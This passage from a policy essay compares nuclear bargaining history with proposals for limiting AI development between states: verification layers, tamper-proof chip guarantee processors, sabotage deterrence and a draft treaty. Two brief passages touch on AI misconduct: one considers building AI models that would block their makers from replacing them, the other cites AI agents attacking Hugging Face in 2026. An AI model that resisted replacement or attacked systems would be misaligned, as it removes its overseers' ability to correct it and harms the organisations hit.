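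Others put more of the blame on Washington. The first reactor was at least five years behind schedule, and some scholars trace the deal's failure to that delay. In January 2002 Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil". A leaked American nuclear review from the same month listed it among the countries the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons against, which was hard to reconcile with the promised assurances. John Bolton, who opposed the deal while at the State Department, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

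The timing does not settle the argument. North Korea was probably acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan by the late 1990s, so Bush's hostility cannot have been the original cause of its cheating. But the reactors were already behind schedule by then, partly because North Korea's 1998 missile test had strained relations, and a government that doubted it would ever get them had a motive to prepare an alternative. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025) reports the complaint about slow construction but adds in a note that "North Korea cheated anyway". Hecker thinks the North always pursued both weapons and a deal to trade them away, according to the Arms Control Association's review of his book, *Hinge Points*. If so, its cheating does not prove that it never meant to trade.

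In return for the payments, North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate the deal, said in 2003 that it could otherwise have had as many as 100 weapons by then. The American share of the cost was small. Between 1995 and 2008 the United States gave North Korea just over $1.3 billion in aid, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014). More than half was food, and about 40 per cent was energy aid, which averaged under $40 million a year. Japan and South Korea were to pay for most of the reactors.

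Some of the later history looks as if the money also encouraged new crises. American aid had fallen to zero by 2006, and that October North Korea tested a nuclear device. In the autumn of 2007 the United States began sending oil again in return for steps to freeze and disable Yongbyon. North Korea took some of those steps and then stopped. A former American official told Volpe that North Korea seemed to have decided "the juice was not worth the squeeze". In February 2012 North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests and long-range missile launches, and the United States planned to send food. North Korea launched a rocket that April, and the United States never sent the food. In 2019 the Trump administration offered aid and investment on top of sanctions relief, but got no agreement.

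If extortion was driving North Korea's nuclear programme, the programme should have slowed when the payments stopped. Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimate in *North Korea Hinge Points* that North Korea had material for no bombs in 2000, four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. The 2000 figure is open to dispute, because the CIA suspected that North Korea had kept one or two bombs' worth of plutonium from before the freeze. Even so, most of the growth came after 2008, when the United States was paying virtually nothing.

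North Korea's nuclear research began in the 1950s, long before anyone offered rewards for ending it, so the case offers little support for the claim that rewards cause states to start dangerous programmes. It offers much more support for the claim that a state with an existing programme will trade it away in parts and keep whatever the agreement fails to cover.

### Too little capability, or too much

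Volpe compared North Korea with other states that used the ability to build a bomb as a bargaining tool. In 1975 the CIA observed that several American allies had done this and predicted that it would become more common. According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018), Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia all tried it over the next four decades.

In these cases the weaker state is the coercer. It threatens to build a bomb unless it gets what it wants, and offers an assurance that it won't build one if it gets it. The hardest part of building a bomb is producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Volpe argues that a state bargains best when it has just learned to produce one of these materials but has not yet made enough for a weapon.

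A state with less capability can make only an empty threat. In 1975 South Korea had contracts with France for a reactor and a plutonium plant, and it wanted the United States to reverse a plan to reduce the American role in defending Asian allies. The United States threatened to reconsider its whole security relationship with South Korea, which then cancelled the French contract.

A state with more nuclear capability finds it harder to convince others that it will not build a bomb. It could build one before anyone had time to stop it, so the other side demands deeper cuts and more inspection. The state also finds it harder to agree to these demands, because scientists, officers and politicians have come to depend on the programme for their budgets and careers, which Volpe calls path dependence.

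The earlier model fits if the roles are reversed. Let t be the chance that the state builds a bomb if nobody pays it, s the chance that it builds one anyway after taking the money, and P the harm this would do to the payer. The payer should offer at most (t − s)P. With P at 100, some invented figures show why the payer's best offer rises and then falls:

| The state's capability | t | s | Most the payer should offer |
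|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and foreign contracts | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Has just begun to make bomb material | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Could build a bomb within weeks | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 |

Volpe's cases fall into four groups. Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972, North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003 all combined a moderate threat with a strong promise and won concessions. Japan won the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War. Japanese leaders privately linked the island's return to Japan's nuclear future, and Japan has remained without nuclear weapons. Iran in 2005 combined a moderate threat with a weak promise, and talks stalled. North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009 had advanced programmes but made weak promises, and they met sanctions. Only Iran in 2013 combined an advanced programme with a strong promise, and it won a deal after years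 of sanctions and a political shift at home.

The set of cases is small, and Volpe judged the strength of each promise himself. He rates North Korea's 1994 promise as strong even though North Korea later broke it, so his theory better explains when a promise persuades the state granting concessions than when the other state keeps it. Libya also appears in Pauly's list of successes for coercion, and whether its disarmament counts as extorting relief or giving in is partly a matter of interpretation.

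Rewards are often unnecessary. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, political scientist William Spaniel's summary of his own research, explains that a state will forgo the bomb without concessions if it fears a preventive war or finds the bomb too expensive. Concessions make sense only for a state that can credibly threaten to build. That limits the concessions needed, but it also gives states a reason to acquire a credible threat. In the formal model behind the summary, the state making the concession avoids this by offering it at once, so the other state never has to start building to prove that it could. Real governments are less certain about each other and tend to wait for proof.

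### What the statistics can and cannot show

The political scientist Rupal Mehta tested the effect of rewards in her 2019 book *Delaying Doomsday*, which combined a statistical analysis of nuclear programmes with studies of India, Iran and North Korea. According to an Air University Press review, she found that states are most likely to give up a programme when the United States offers them benefits, including ways for leaders to save face, and threatens sanctions or worse if they continue. The reviewer objected that her data recorded sanctions only as present or absent, which treats a ban on one official's travel like an oil embargo. He also thought she should have examined whether threats of force made states want the bomb in the first place.

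In a presentation on Korea, Petrovics (2018) reported that coercion was more likely to push a state towards nuclear weapons than away from them, however powerful the coercer was. States were most likely to reverse course after a rival offered them nuclear cooperation. She warned that such cooperation can also increase the recipient's nuclear capability, and that it did little to address North Korea's domestic reasons for wanting the bomb.

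Both results may partly reflect which states get threats and which get offers. Governments threaten the most determined states, which would probably continue anyway, and offer cooperation to states that already seem willing to stop. Pauly reports that scholars generally think rewards improve the prospects of diplomacy, even at the risk of exploitation.

None of this quite answers the extortion objection, which is that rewarding one state may lead others to start programmes. A study of how programmes end would count a reward as a success if it persuaded one state to stop, even if two others started programmes because of it. The best evidence on imitation is the historical count, which is reassuringly low. Only a few dozen states have ever built facilities for making bomb material, and Volpe names about a dozen that used nuclear technology to bargain. This is partly because such facilities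 are hard to build. Iran needed 17 years to get its first centrifuge plant running.

### Rules that limit extortion, and what they cost

The Agreed Framework paid North Korea for freezing particular buildings and left full inspections until later. A better rule is to pay for a condition that inspectors can verify across the whole country, for as long as it lasts. Under a compute cap, a state would earn nothing for cancelling one alarming training run, but would be paid for each year in which inspectors accounted for all its advanced chips and found no run above the cap. This removes the profit from creating a crisis. But verification is slow, since the IAEA expected to need three to four years to finish its inspections in North Korea, and the payments continue indefinitely. The rule also leaves a government with nothing to offer a state whose forbidden run will finish next week.

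Another rule is to offer the same terms to states that never raced. In the example at the start of this section, a state expected to gain 5 by starting a programme in the hope of selling it. If every state receives 6 for staying out and loses it by starting, no such state gains by starting. The universal benefit can therefore be much smaller than the 50 that would buy out an existing programme. But it must go to everyone, which costs 900 with 150 members, and a government worried about a single racer could pay that racer 50 instead. A benefit of 6 would also not satisfy a state that values the programme highly for its own sake.

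The NPT already rewards restraint to some extent by promising its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. But such a benefit may help its recipient build what the treaty forbids. The United States was India's leading supplier of nuclear technology and materials from 1955 to 1965, before the treaty existed, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pauly recommends that rewards not shift the balance of power.

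Delivering rewards in instalments, as the 2014 interim deal with Iran did, limits how much a cheating state can take. Volpe would also keep the larger benefits for the later steps. In North Korea, instalments suited oil well, since KEDO could ship it by the tanker. They did not suit the reactors, the main reward, because a half-built reactor is useless to a country short of electricity. Instalments also create more occasions for dispute, and a state that has received the last one has no further reward to lose.

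Benefits can also lapse when a state breaks the rules. KEDO stopped supplying oil in 2002 because North Korea had cheated on enrichment, although it was still keeping its plutonium freeze. North Korea ended the freeze once the oil stopped. Hecker calls the American decision to walk away disastrous in the summary of his book in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*. KEDO could have cut part of the oil and kept supplying the rest for as long as Yongbyon stayed shut. That would have kept the freeze, but North Korea would still have received oil while cheating. Whether that is worse than losing the freeze depends on how soon the secret programme could produce a weapon, which American officials didn't know in 2002.

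### Who could threaten to race for payment?

A country that announces a national superintelligence project but has no advanced chips is in the position of South Korea in 1975, because its suppliers can end the threat by refusing to sell. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the United States restricts who may buy them. Countries with large data centres, cheap electricity and enough engineers have more leverage. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are buying American chips in large numbers, but as long as they need American replacements, the United States can respond to a threat by threatening to withhold them. A country might also threaten to host foreign developers who want to escape a cap, which would require fewer engineers of its own.

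Extortion would be cheaper with AI than with nuclear weapons in one important way because a data centre earns money, whereas a centrifuge plant is expensive and brings sanctions. If a data centre costs 30 and brings in 35 from ordinary customers, the state makes a profit on its bargaining chip, and nobody can tell whether it built the data centre for business or to be paid to give it up. AI also has no clear threshold like having enough plutonium for a bomb, so a payer would have trouble judging which threats to take seriously. Both problems are reasons to pay only for what inspectors can count.

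The United States and China are at the far end of Volpe's curve. Each could race without outside help, and each has companies, investors and armed forces with a stake in continuing, so a promise by either to stop would be hard to believe. Neither is likely to race just to be rewarded for stopping. But China might ask the United States to end its chip controls in return for accepting a cap, which Washington might call extortion and Beijing the removal of a punishment.

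Several proposals for AI agreements include benefits open to all members. These could remove most smaller countries' incentive for extortion, provided that countries would lose the benefits if they raced to develop AI. The benefits would do little to restrain the United States and China, which would supply most of them and whose main reward for restraint would be the other's restraint.

A country could still hold out for special terms. A cap protects nobody if a major country stays outside it, so the last country to join can ask for more than the rest received. Each government may then find it sensible to pay. If a government would gain 40 by buying the country off and the price is 10, the only reason to refuse is that paying may encourage the next country to make demands. An agreement could require every member to approve any special payment, so that one frightened government couldn't concede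 on behalf of the others. But this rule would also let a single member block a cheap bargain in a real emergency, and governments could get around it by paying in secret, as Kennedy did when he agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey. Secrecy would keep other states from learning that the threat had worked until the deal leaked.

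## What would a state fear if it limited its own AI work?

In 2025 an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would consider pausing work on its most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing whether a rival will keep its side of a deal. Pauly uses the term differently, to mean that a stronger threat weakens the promise that comes with it.

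A government that accepted a limit would have other worries, and some would remain even if its rival signed and kept to the same limit.

### How each fear could come true

The state would fear that its rival might race ahead in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a government that lets some of its chips "go missing" and moves them to a hidden data centre. As long as smugglers take some chips every year, nobody can easily prove that the government was responsible. The government could also stockpile chips that fall below the agreement's threshold, or press its companies to falsify their records. It might not need one large site, because developers are learning to spread a training run across several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips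 from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

A country that pulled ahead could also use its advantage to make new demands. It might tell the weaker country to close its chip factories, or to give way in a territorial dispute unrelated to AI. The weaker country would be less able to refuse than when it signed the agreement.

Inspections could reveal a state's secrets. An inspector who checks how a company trained a model may learn how to train a similar one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without proper restraints could compromise sensitive information. A list of data centres would also help an air force choose targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that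 Washington had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on those forces.

A state could comply fully and still be sabotaged, because its ordinary activity can look like cheating. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM, describes a scenario in which China buys advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials mistake the purchases for a race to superintelligence and activate their sabotage plans. If China had earlier understated its progress to avoid such an attack, the officials would have little reason to believe its denials.

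Finally, the gap could become permanent. If advanced AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could keep growing. Aarne and Petrie think other countries could find it practically impossible to catch up while that growth lasted, and that the leader might develop technology that made those countries' nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. A country that had paused during those years could not make up the time by racing afterwards.

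### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

When the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, it kept the rest of its nuclear forces, so it could still have punished the United States if Kennedy had broken his promise not to invade the island. A state that limits its AI programme may be giving up the capability it would need to punish a broken promise later.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when both would do better to settle and avoid the losses of war. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that it has a motive to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem. Even if two states understand each other perfectly and both want a bargain, they may fail to reach one because one state would later gain by breaking it and no authority could make it keep its word.

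Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem in several kinds of dispute, including those in which a concession now makes the other side stronger later. As a hypothetical example, suppose two countries divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. One of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. By fighting now, that country expects to gain 0.7 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 560.

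If the declining country keeps the peace, its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent next year. From then on it can insist only on what it could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 900, or 144. To make peace as good as war, the rising country would have to hand over 416 this year, but there is only 100 to divide. It would have to promise the other 316 for later years, when it will have no reason to keep that promise. So the declining country fights, although the war destroys 200 that the two could have shared.

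*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

The same difficulty can stop a state from accepting a compute cap in the first place. In the earlier model, a state complies when (t − s)P + R is greater than V. Let s, the chance of punishment after compliance, now include new demands from a stronger rival, and treat P and V as yearly amounts. With t at 0.7, P at 100, V at 40 and no reward, a cap that lets the rival pull ahead might look like this:

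| Year of the agreement | s | Pressure to comply, (t − s)P | Value of what the state gives up, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 40 |

A government that looked only at the first two years would sign. Over five years, however, the pressure adds up to 150 and the state gives up 200, so a government that considered the whole period would refuse. It could sign and plan to leave in the third year, but by then its engineers might have moved abroad and its rival would be further ahead.

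A reward of a little over 10 a year would close the gap if the rival paid it in full. But the last payments would fall due after the rival had become stronger, so the state has good reason to doubt it would receive them. It would be safer to ask for more than 50 at the start, or for a deposit with a third party. If the rival kept to a cap that preserved the balance, s might stay near 0.10 and the state would need no reward.

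### Would the gains come too slowly for anyone to dominate?

These fears assume that AI can shift power quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. If they are right, there would be no single moment at which a leading country could overwhelm the others.

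Slower change makes bargains easier. In the war example, suppose the declining country's chance of winning falls from 70 to 65 per cent in the first year. It could then insist on 468 from the second year onwards, so the rising country would have to hand over only 92 this year, which it could do.

The gains may also be uneven. A country with the best language models may have fewer factories to build drones, and its rivals would probably see a large military build-up before it was complete. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for considerably less than its American competitors had spent on their models. This suggests that followers can sometimes catch up cheaply. But according to AI Frontiers, the release surprised senior American officials, and a government can't adjust its bargains to a gradual change that it doesn't notice.

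Slow change doesn't remove the danger entirely. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models power shifts over many periods, finds that even relatively slow ones can cause preventive war. In the invented example, if the two countries were dividing benefits for twenty years instead of ten, the same 5-point fall would require a first-year payment of 132, which is more than they have.

Aarne and Petrie give another reason to expect leads to last. More efficient methods let small developers build what only large ones could before, but large developers can usually use the same methods to build something better. A country with more chips may therefore stay ahead even if every discovery spreads.

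The most relevant event of 2026 was the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Aarne and Petrie had said it was hard to predict whether AI could change military power without new physical equipment, for example through cyber attacks. The attack suggests that it could, since it required no new ships or missiles. But breaking into a private company is much easier than disabling a nuclear-armed state's forces. The attack is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up one form of conflict, but weak evidence that a state leading in AI could dominate all the others.

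The other evidence from 2026 is about what governments believe. In November Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Both would make sense even if AI gains were gradual. But they suggest to a Chinese official that Washington would not give up an advantage voluntarily, and that expectation is enough to create a commitment problem.

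### What can verification settle?

Verification can help with hidden information, and it can also reduce the commitment problem when the shift in power comes from something a state has to build. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments. A rival that can see such an investment can usually deter it by threatening to attack, but a rival that can't may attack a state that isn't building anything. Their example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched over forbidden weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

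AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a chip carries no physical trace of the computations it has done. Nuclear inspectors can also estimate how long a country would need to make a bomb and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly.

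Baker and colleagues divide the job into checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They limit the problem to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, they propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
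|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and less secure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record signals such as power use, and a trusted set of computers repeats samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
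| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

They think that each of the six layers, fully developed, could provide separate evidence of compliance. Suppose the layers are independent and each has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation in a given year. The chance that at least one detects it is then 95 per cent. But if each layer also has a 5 per cent chance a year of raising a false alarm about a complying state, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent a year, which is worrying if the response is sabotage.

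In this invented example, requiring two layers to agree before anyone imposes a penalty would cut the chance of a false accusation to about 3 per cent and the chance of detection to 77 per cent. A single alarm could still lead to questions or an extra inspection. Real layers would not be fully independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably falsify its records too. The example still shows why a state that fears sabotage should care as much about the rule for acting on evidence as about the number of sensors.

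The methods that governments could use soonest also tend to reveal the most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most other methods need years of research. It suggests that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Such access would reassure a state that fears its rivals are racing in secret, but it would not ease fears of spying.

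A partial answer is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The same study describes clusters of 128 chips with fast links inside each cluster and very slow links outside it. Each cluster could still run models for customers, but using many clusters together to train a large model would be inefficient. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code.

### A rule built into the chip

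Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that would check compliance without handing secrets to foreign inspectors. It would work in these steps:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign them.
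3. The processors on many chips combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model's training used less computation than the cap. They don't reveal the exact amount or the model itself.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow tiny fuses that destroy the chip.

A government could use the guarantee processor only to prove what its chips had done, or the processor could enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above the cap. Either way, the design would be public so that experts from every country could examine it.

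The device could require a software update about every three months to keep the rules current, and stop the chip from working without one. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any change, so neither the United States nor China could on its own loosen the cap for its own chips or tighten it for the other's.

The deadline would also let any one government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign anything, and it could demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. If the United States and China were the only approvers, a majority would mean both, so one signature would have to be enough. But then a government could agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Keeping each government's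 signing key in a device that can't approve two versions for the same period could prevent this, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

An ordinary promise lasts only as long as the government that made it wants to keep it. If devices on the chips enforced the rules, a government that changed its mind would need its rival's signature, a way to break the devices, or new chips without them. China's signature would still be needed in ten years even if China had fallen far behind, which directly addresses the commitment problem. But a much stronger United States might threaten China until it signed. And any country that can make its own advanced chips could leave the agreement gradually by producing unrestricted ones, though the others would have time to respond.

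Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, because if one side stopped complying, the other could do the same at once. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly bypassed the device blocking its chips could race while its rival's chips were still blocked.

They use a simple model to estimate when a government would gain by cheating. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If winning is worth W, the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe is D, and the first side to cheat wins with probability p, cheating is worth W(1 − D)p. The agreement holds if that is less than 1. With W at 1.5 and D at 10 per cent, a government would gain by cheating only if its chance of winning were above 74 per cent.

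Whether a government cheats depends heavily on W, the value it places on winning. If it puts W at 3, it will cheat with only a 37 per cent chance of winning. The model also assumes that the current balance of power survives as long as both sides comply, so it covers the fear of secret racing but not the fear that a rival will pull ahead within the rules.

### What the hardware leaves open

Companies have already installed large numbers of AI chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a census based on manufacturers' records, then carrying out inspections and retrofitting some chips. They expect the census to cover most of the chips, because a few companies own the vast majority. Proving that no government has a secret data centre would be much harder. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, which are too scattered for one buyer to collect in large numbers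 without attracting attention.

A state might also fear that its rival had hidden a weakness in the device. Researchers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening American encryption standards. One solution is to pass everything through two processors, one designed by each side, and lock the chip if their results differ. The two sides would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors, or put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

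Inspectors could test a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 faulty devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the fault if it affected a single device. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. Sampling therefore protects much better against a secret training programme than against theft. A software flaw that somebody could exploit remotely might affect every device at once, however carefully the factory had built them.

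Even perfect hardware would enforce only the rules that negotiators had written. A guarantee processor can't detect whether someone is searching for flaws in a computer system to repair them or to attack it. Under a cap on training, a country with more chips could run more AI research assistants, use them to find better methods, and train a stronger model with the same amount of computation. A limit on each country's total stock of chips would slow this, but the country with fewer chips would probably object to a limit that preserved the other's lead.

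Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that might address this last danger. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead, for example by capping total computing capacity or letting each side veto the other's largest training runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading country continue as long as it did not develop weapons or defences that threatened the others' independence.

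A leading country would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee rather than a balance-of-power guarantee, because it would keep most of the benefits of its lead. But inspectors might have to monitor its entire research system to make sure it wasn't working on, say, a new kind of missile defence. The lagging country would know that if the promise failed, it would be weaker than when it accepted. The lagging country's best chance of getting a balance-of-power guarantee is therefore early, while it can still threaten to race or to withhold its cooperation.

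## What have AI proposals offered to states that hold back?

A country that wanted a rival to promise restraint now, while it still had something to bargain with, could borrow terms from several published proposals. These can be compared by what a state would suffer for refusing limits, what it would get for accepting them, who would enforce the promise of those benefits, and what would happen if whoever made that promise broke it.

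### Sabotage as the threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe MAIM, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They argue that one state's bid for AI dominance endangers the others because that state could either succeed and impose its will on them, or lose control of its AI and get everyone killed.

The threat they propose rises in steps. Spies first read developers' messages, then hackers or bribed insiders secretly spoil training runs. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by physical strikes on them, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think no treaty is necessary because states only have to recognise that they are already in this situation.

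A state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so holding back protects a state only if its rivals can tell that it has held back. Suppose that one state in ten is secretly racing, that a rival's spies raise the alarm over 80 per cent of the racers and 20 per cent of the other states, and that every alarm leads to sabotage. In the earlier model, t (the chance of punishment after defiance) is then 0.8 and s (the chance after compliance) is 0.2, so a state still has good reason to comply. But complying states suffer 69 per cent of the sabotage, because there are nine times as many of them.

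Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer complying states an outright promise of safety. They come closest when they recommend that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make attacks on data centres that only run consumer services less likely. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. They also advise building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, though this wouldn't make a mistaken attack less likely.

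They also propose formal understandings, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. A state that accepted this would be agreeing to stay easy to sabotage, so it would have even more need of a promise that nobody would sabotage it without cause.

A complying state's only protection is its ability to retaliate. If the United States attacked a compliant Chinese data centre, China could attack an American one. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives cover to many kinds of cyberattack. They count this as an advantage because a deniable attack causes less diplomatic damage. It is a serious problem for a complying state, which can't punish a breach that it mistakes for a software fault.

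Holding back would not necessarily get China better chips either. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss export controls mainly as a way to keep AI chips from terrorists and small rogue states, but their example of smuggling is a shipment rerouted from Singapore to China. They also want the Western world to stay at the forefront. China could therefore give up its bid for superintelligence, escape sabotage, and still face the chip controls.

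The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that once AI has made countries richer and relations have improved, states might jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". The paper doesn't specify who would pay whom, or how much, so a state deciding today whether to hold back would be relying on a deal that nobody has yet negotiated.

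### Would China believe an American promise?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat behind MAIM is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. During the Cold War, a superpower that did nothing was fairly safe because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides stand ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence.

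Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the threat more seriously. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
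- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would work as its supporters predict. The probabilities are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each of its steps is fairly likely.

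Critics of MAIM also object that nobody has drawn a clear line that states must not cross, so the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without provoking an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty can itself deter, as it deters Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. Delaney also argues that China could start with small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington roughly where the line was. Both replies are reasonable as accounts of deterrence, but they offer little to a government that wants to comply. It would have to guess how far back to stay, or find out by being attacked.

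Delaney also asks whether the United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government. He finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind Washington once it had superintelligence, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work on it. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the technology, so that American AI models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a model without that rule.

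China would need a way to check that the rule was in place, and Delaney expects that the United States might not want to accept such a strict limit. An AI that stops its makers from replacing it is also close to what people fear when they worry about losing control of AI, so this assurance might reduce one of the dangers behind MAIM by increasing the other.

American self-interest may be a better basis for trust. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to guarantee victory from one so large that the United States would lose almost nothing by winning. In the first case, crushing China would still use up resources, end profitable trade and perhaps expose American cities to surviving nuclear weapons. The United States might keep its promise because breaking it would be wasteful, but this protection would disappear if the advantage kept growing.

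Delaney lists credible commitments that the United States won't crush China among the policies for people who would rather see America race ahead than see MAIM succeed. Such a commitment would reward China for refraining from sabotage and accepting an American lead. If China wanted both countries to slow down, it would need a different promise. Delaney thinks such a deal is possible, because a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

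### A draft treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, set out a full set of terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Joining would require leading developers to stop work already under way, so the demand is a form of compellence.

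A member that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips, or sanctions. The last resort would be a "Protective Action", which could mean hacking a data centre, seizing its chips or bombing it. Members could also take such action against countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

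In return, members could keep using AI. Only they could own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make them, and they would have to accept inspections. Chip sales between members would have a "presumption of approval", and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. The commentary describes the incentive to join as being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states".

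Access to chips is only an assurance for a country that can already buy them, but it would also be a reward for China, since the United States currently withholds some of the best American chips. The United States could still refuse to let China have chip-making equipment, because each transfer would need both countries' consent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is a lot to ask of a country they expect to help lead the plan.

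The draft also limits how members may punish. They would need "credible evidence" of forbidden work, and could not use a Protective Action as a pretext for "territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction" or wider military aims. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for ending the attack. Of the proposals compared here, this requirement best answers Schelling's worry about demands like "go back", because the target would know how much compliance is enough.

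An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would enforce these limits. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff.

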